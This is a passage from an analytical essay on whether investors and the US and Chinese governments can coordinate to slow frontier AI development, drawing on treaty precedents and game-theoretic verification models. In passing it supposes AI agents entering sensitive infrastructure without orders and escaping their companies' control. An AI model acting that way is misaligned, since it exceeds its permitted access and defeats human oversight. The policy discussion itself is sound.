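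Fund managers also owe duties to their clients, and usually have to show that a demand serves the clients' financial interests. A fund that owns the whole market can argue that a disaster would cost its clients more than slower AI would. A fund that has bet heavily on one AI company would find this harder to argue. Funds that track a stock index can't easily threaten to sell, because they have to hold whatever is in the index. They can still vote, but Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta.

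A planned stock market listing can add to the pressure for growth. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic listed on 19 November after warning investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning Amodei announced the training delay. The rise suggests that a short delay need not drive investors away, but it doesn't show that they welcomed restraint, because index funds had to buy the shares that day and Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in its prospectus.

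### Earlier attempts by investors

In 2019, Amazon's shareholders voted on two proposals about its facial recognition software. One would have stopped the company from selling the software to governments unless its board was satisfied that the sales would not contribute to human rights violations, and it won about 2 per cent of the vote. The other, which asked only for an independent study of the risks, won about 28 per cent. Amazon suspended police use of the software a year later, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, so public pressure probably mattered more than the vote.

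When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. He was back within five days. The board had accused him of a lack of candour, not of moving too fast, so the investors weren't clearly opposing restraint. But the episode shows that investors can act together quickly when they all want the same thing and have the staff on their side.

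The closest precedent for a coalition against a global risk is Climate Action 100+, which investors founded in 2017 to press the largest corporate emitters of greenhouse gases. It grew to about 700 members while they had to do little more than ask companies for plans. Roughly three-quarters of the targeted companies announced net-zero goals, although many governments were asking for the same thing. In 2023 the coalition shifted its emphasis from disclosure to emissions cuts, which required more of its members. Early the next year it lost some of its largest members. JPMorgan's and State Street's fund management arms left, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international business, citing its legal duties to clients in the United States.

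A small investor can sometimes win seats on a company's board by persuading a few large shareholders. In 2021 the hedge fund Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil, won three board seats with the support of the biggest fund managers. The fund wanted ExxonMobil to prepare for a world that uses less oil. Two years later the company agreed to buy another oil producer for about $60 billion, so the new directors did not turn it away from oil.

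Competition law can apply to investors too. In 2024 Texas and several other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, claiming that the three firms had used their shares in rival coal companies to reduce coal production. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to go ahead. Owning shares in several AI companies gives investors a reason to want them all to slow down, but investors who pressed for this could face a similar claim.

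## Restraint by states

Governments can force companies to slow down, but nobody can force the United States or China to, so the two leading AI powers will hold back only if each chooses to. The UN Security Council can issue orders that bind every member state, but either country can veto them. The International Court of Justice can generally hear a case against a state only if that state accepts its jurisdiction.

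### What changes when the members are governments

A state has procedures for making decisions and removing inconsistencies between them, so it comes much closer to Pettit and Rovane's idea of a group agent than humanity does. It can also bind many people at once. If the American and Chinese governments agreed on a limit and each made it law, every AI company in both countries would have to obey it. Only the two governments would then need assurance about each other, rather than a dozen companies or thousands of researchers.

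But each government also has to satisfy people at home. In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a game on two levels, in which a leader needs terms that both the other government and enough people in her own country will accept. In the US, for example, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Two presidents could work out together what was best for both countries and still fail to get it approved at home.

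A later government may also abandon an agreement that an earlier one joined. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. In Smerilli's model a person wavers between "I" and "we", and a democracy can waver in much the same way when it changes presidents. China's leader doesn't face this kind of election, but outsiders find it harder to tell whether his government is keeping its word.

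### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

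The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, though it wouldn't slow anyone down. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure without being ordered to. It is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

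The governments' statements in September didn't define "incident". 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed what the November talks could settle: what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and what happens if a side fails to report. Without such details, each government could keep its promise as it understands it and still not do what the other expects.

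Trump has refused to slow AI development. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that after the September summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year. On 19 November, at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. The next day he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says he gave no details of what they would be or when they would apply.

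Bessent reported the most specific result. He said the two presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should start without human involvement, and that competition over AI would not affect this, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same week, the US government further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

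This understanding is probably not common knowledge between the two governments. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentioned keeping AI under human control but no military limits. It also notes that Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons in human hands. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new understanding. Each leader probably wants to keep control of his own forces, so both may keep humans in charge even without an agreement.

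UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the round took place on that date or what it produced.

### From a bioweapons ban to a full pause

In his September essay, Amodei proposed several levels of agreement with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes them as ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, with a speed limit on recursive self-improvement in between. The levels differ in how much the two governments agree and in how easily each could check on the other.

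| Agreement | Do both governments think it best for both? | Could each see the other comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI-assisted bioweapons | Probably | Partly |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Apparently not | Not with current methods |
| Full pause | No | Only in part |

A ban on AI-assisted bioweapons requires the least from the parties. An engineered epidemic could spread from either country to the other, so each has its own reason to stop its companies' models from helping terrorists. Each can also test the models that the other's companies release to the public. But neither could easily detect a secret government programme. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system of inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

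Governments would find it much harder to agree on a speed limit. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he wants tighter controls on the chips China can buy. A limit that slowed both countries equally would preserve the American lead, so China would gain from it only if the reduction in danger were worth more than the chance to catch up. The Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

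The New Indian Express applies the model by Roussel and colleagues to this disagreement. In the model, when the leader would pause and the laggard would race, the laggard changes its mind if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not if it loses access to chips. If that is right, showing China evidence of dangerous incidents might do more for a joint slowdown than export controls. Amodei could reply that a longer lead lets the United States slow down without China's agreement. If Trump is right that the lead is at least a year, waiting 90 days before using a new AI model to improve the next one would use up at most a quarter of it.

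The speed limit is also hard to check. Amodei's precedent is SALT, the arms talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles. Each side could count the other's missile launchers by satellite, but nobody can measure the rate of AI self-improvement that way. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Governments could limit something easier to measure, such as the number of chips, but companies might then improve their software faster. Something similar happened after the first SALT agreement in 1972, which limited launchers but not warheads. Both sides then fitted several warheads to each missile.

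A full pause has the least support, since Trump rejects even a slowdown. It might be easier to define than a speed limit, because any training of a more capable model would break it. But outsiders would struggle to tell whether data centres running existing AI services were also training new models. A country that paused while its rival secretly carried on could also lose more than it would if the rival broke a narrow ban. So a pause would require far more assurance than a bioweapons ban, and it is unclear where that would come from.

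### Treaties that wait for enough members

Like the treaty in Sugden's comparison, many real treaties take effect only once enough countries have ratified them. How well this works depends on which countries the threshold includes.

| | Kyoto Protocol | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Cut developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions | Ban all nuclear test explosions |
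| **Agreed** | December 1997 | September 1996 |
| **Threshold** | 55 countries, including developed countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | All 44 countries on a list of those with nuclear reactors |
| **Took effect** | February 2005 | Not yet |
| **Holdouts** | United States | China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, United States |

The United States accounted for about 36 per cent of the emissions that counted towards Kyoto's threshold, and Russia for about 17 per cent. After President Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, it could still take effect, but only if Russia ratified it. Russia did so in November 2004, after the European Union had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization. Russia's emissions had also fallen so far since the Soviet collapse that it did not need to make further cuts.

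Kyoto shows that a threshold can work even when the largest party stays out. But the threshold also gave Russia a chance to bargain, and it could not ensure that members would comply once the treaty took effect. Canada withdrew in 2011, when its emissions were far above its target, and faced no penalty.

All 44 countries must ratify the test ban treaty for it to take effect, so any one of them can block it, as in the earlier example where all five companies had to hold back. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. Even if both countries ratified now, North Korea could still block the treaty.

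Yet countries have mostly stopped testing. They carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1998, but from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion. Most of the countries that held back therefore did so without waiting for the treaty to take effect. This is encouraging for matched restraint on AI, though the comparison is not close. The United States had already tested more than a thousand devices and could maintain its weapons without testing more, whereas an AI company that stopped training new models would soon fall behind.

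An AI treaty could copy the Kyoto Protocol's design by requiring ratification from countries that together hold, say, 90 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips. It could not take effect without the largest holders, but no small country could veto it.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to use his country's presidency of the G20 to reach a wider agreement, an AI "pact", in Manchester in November 2027. The pact would need American and Chinese approval, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarizes a report by Politico. Britain can convene the other countries but can't make them agree. Countries without leading AI companies could set standards among themselves, but that wouldn't slow the development of the most capable systems.

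### What verification adds

A treaty's threshold shows a country that others have promised to hold back, but the country needs verification to see whether they are doing so. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which they could not reliably detect from a distance. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty covers underground tests too, and a worldwide network of sensors now monitors for them.

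The fishing game from the first section shows why detection can be enough to sustain restraint without an enforcer. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a probability *d* of noticing the other's overfishing in time to overfish too, in which case both get 2.

If Bob intends to hold back, cheating brings Ann 4 if he doesn't notice in time and 2 if he does, so on average she gets:

4(1 − *d*) + 2*d* = 4 − 2*d*

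If *d* is more than one half, this is less than the 3 she would get by holding back. Bob's response is believable without a court, because overfishing is his best reply once he knows she is overfishing. Good enough verification therefore turns this Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt.

It also makes trusting Bob less risky. If Ann holds back while he cheats, she now gets 1 + *d* on average instead of 1. Let *p* be the probability that he holds back. Holding back is better for her if:

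3*p* + (1 + *d*)(1 − *p*) > (4 − 2*d*)*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so *p* > (1 − *d*)/*d*

She has to be about 67 per cent sure of Bob if *d* is 60 per cent, but only about 11 per cent sure if *d* is 90 per cent. Verification can therefore replace much of the trust that rivals lack, though each still needs some reason to expect the other to start by holding back.

The calculation depends on noticing cheating "in time". If a few months of secret AI self-improvement could give one country a lasting advantage, its rival might discover it too late to respond. Inspectors would then have to be close enough to see it early, as Amodei wants his embedded evaluators to be.

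Rival states have accepted inspection by each other before. Under a 1987 treaty that banned their medium-range land-based missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years, through the Soviet collapse. The United States still withdrew from the treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it. Foreign inspectors at an AI company would also pose a greater risk to secrets than inspectors outside a missile factory did, because a few stolen files could contain an entire model.

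Mistaken accusations can also end cooperation. If Ann wrongly thinks Bob is cheating and responds, he may take her response for cheating, and both will go back to overfishing. An incident channel could help states avoid this, even though it limits nothing. A government could use it to explain that its companies' agents had escaped, and show evidence before the other government retaliated.

### Whether rival states can reason as "we"

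Some scholars think a shared danger can change how states see one another. The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in 1999 that interdependence and a common fate can help states come to share an identity. These resemble the conditions that Bacharach thought lead people to see a problem as "ours". Ronald Reagan told the United Nations in 1987 that countries would quickly forget their differences if they faced an alien threat. Two years earlier, he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had jointly declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.

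Amodei and "Pacing the Frontier" similarly describe AI that escapes human control as a danger to everyone. Trump said that he and Xi would make guardrails together, "the two of us". But when Bessent said of the AI race "We must stay ahead", he meant the United States (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Team reasoning allows for both, since the same people can be a team for one decision and rivals in another. Bessent likewise treats military safeguards and the race as separate matters.

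Sceptics think that the language of "we" explains little. John Mearsheimer argued in the 1990s that international institutions mostly reflect the interests of powerful states and have little independent influence. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom pointed out in 1996 that states may keep so many of their treaties because most treaties require little that they wouldn't have done anyway. Russia's ratification of Kyoto fits this view, and so does the 1963 ban, since its members could keep testing underground. The sceptics would predict, apparently correctly so far, that the United States and China will agree on bioweapons and human control of weapons, but not on a speed limit that requires either of them to give up much.

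Their argument is weaker if the two countries are in a stag hunt, because interests alone could not explain whether they both show restraint or race each other. Identifying with a common group could lead them to restraint, but so could good inspections or a record of cooperation. Interests can also change as governments learn more about the danger. A treaty that follows a frightening accident might seem to come from a new sense of "we" when each side had only changed its mind about the risks.

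The best evidence for team reasoning by states would be a government that kept a promise against its own interests when it could have cheated undetected. The Soviet Union did the opposite, secretly continuing its biological weapons programme after promising to give up such weapons. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same or having any assurance that it would, but he also believed that a country with nuclear weapons had little need of biological ones.
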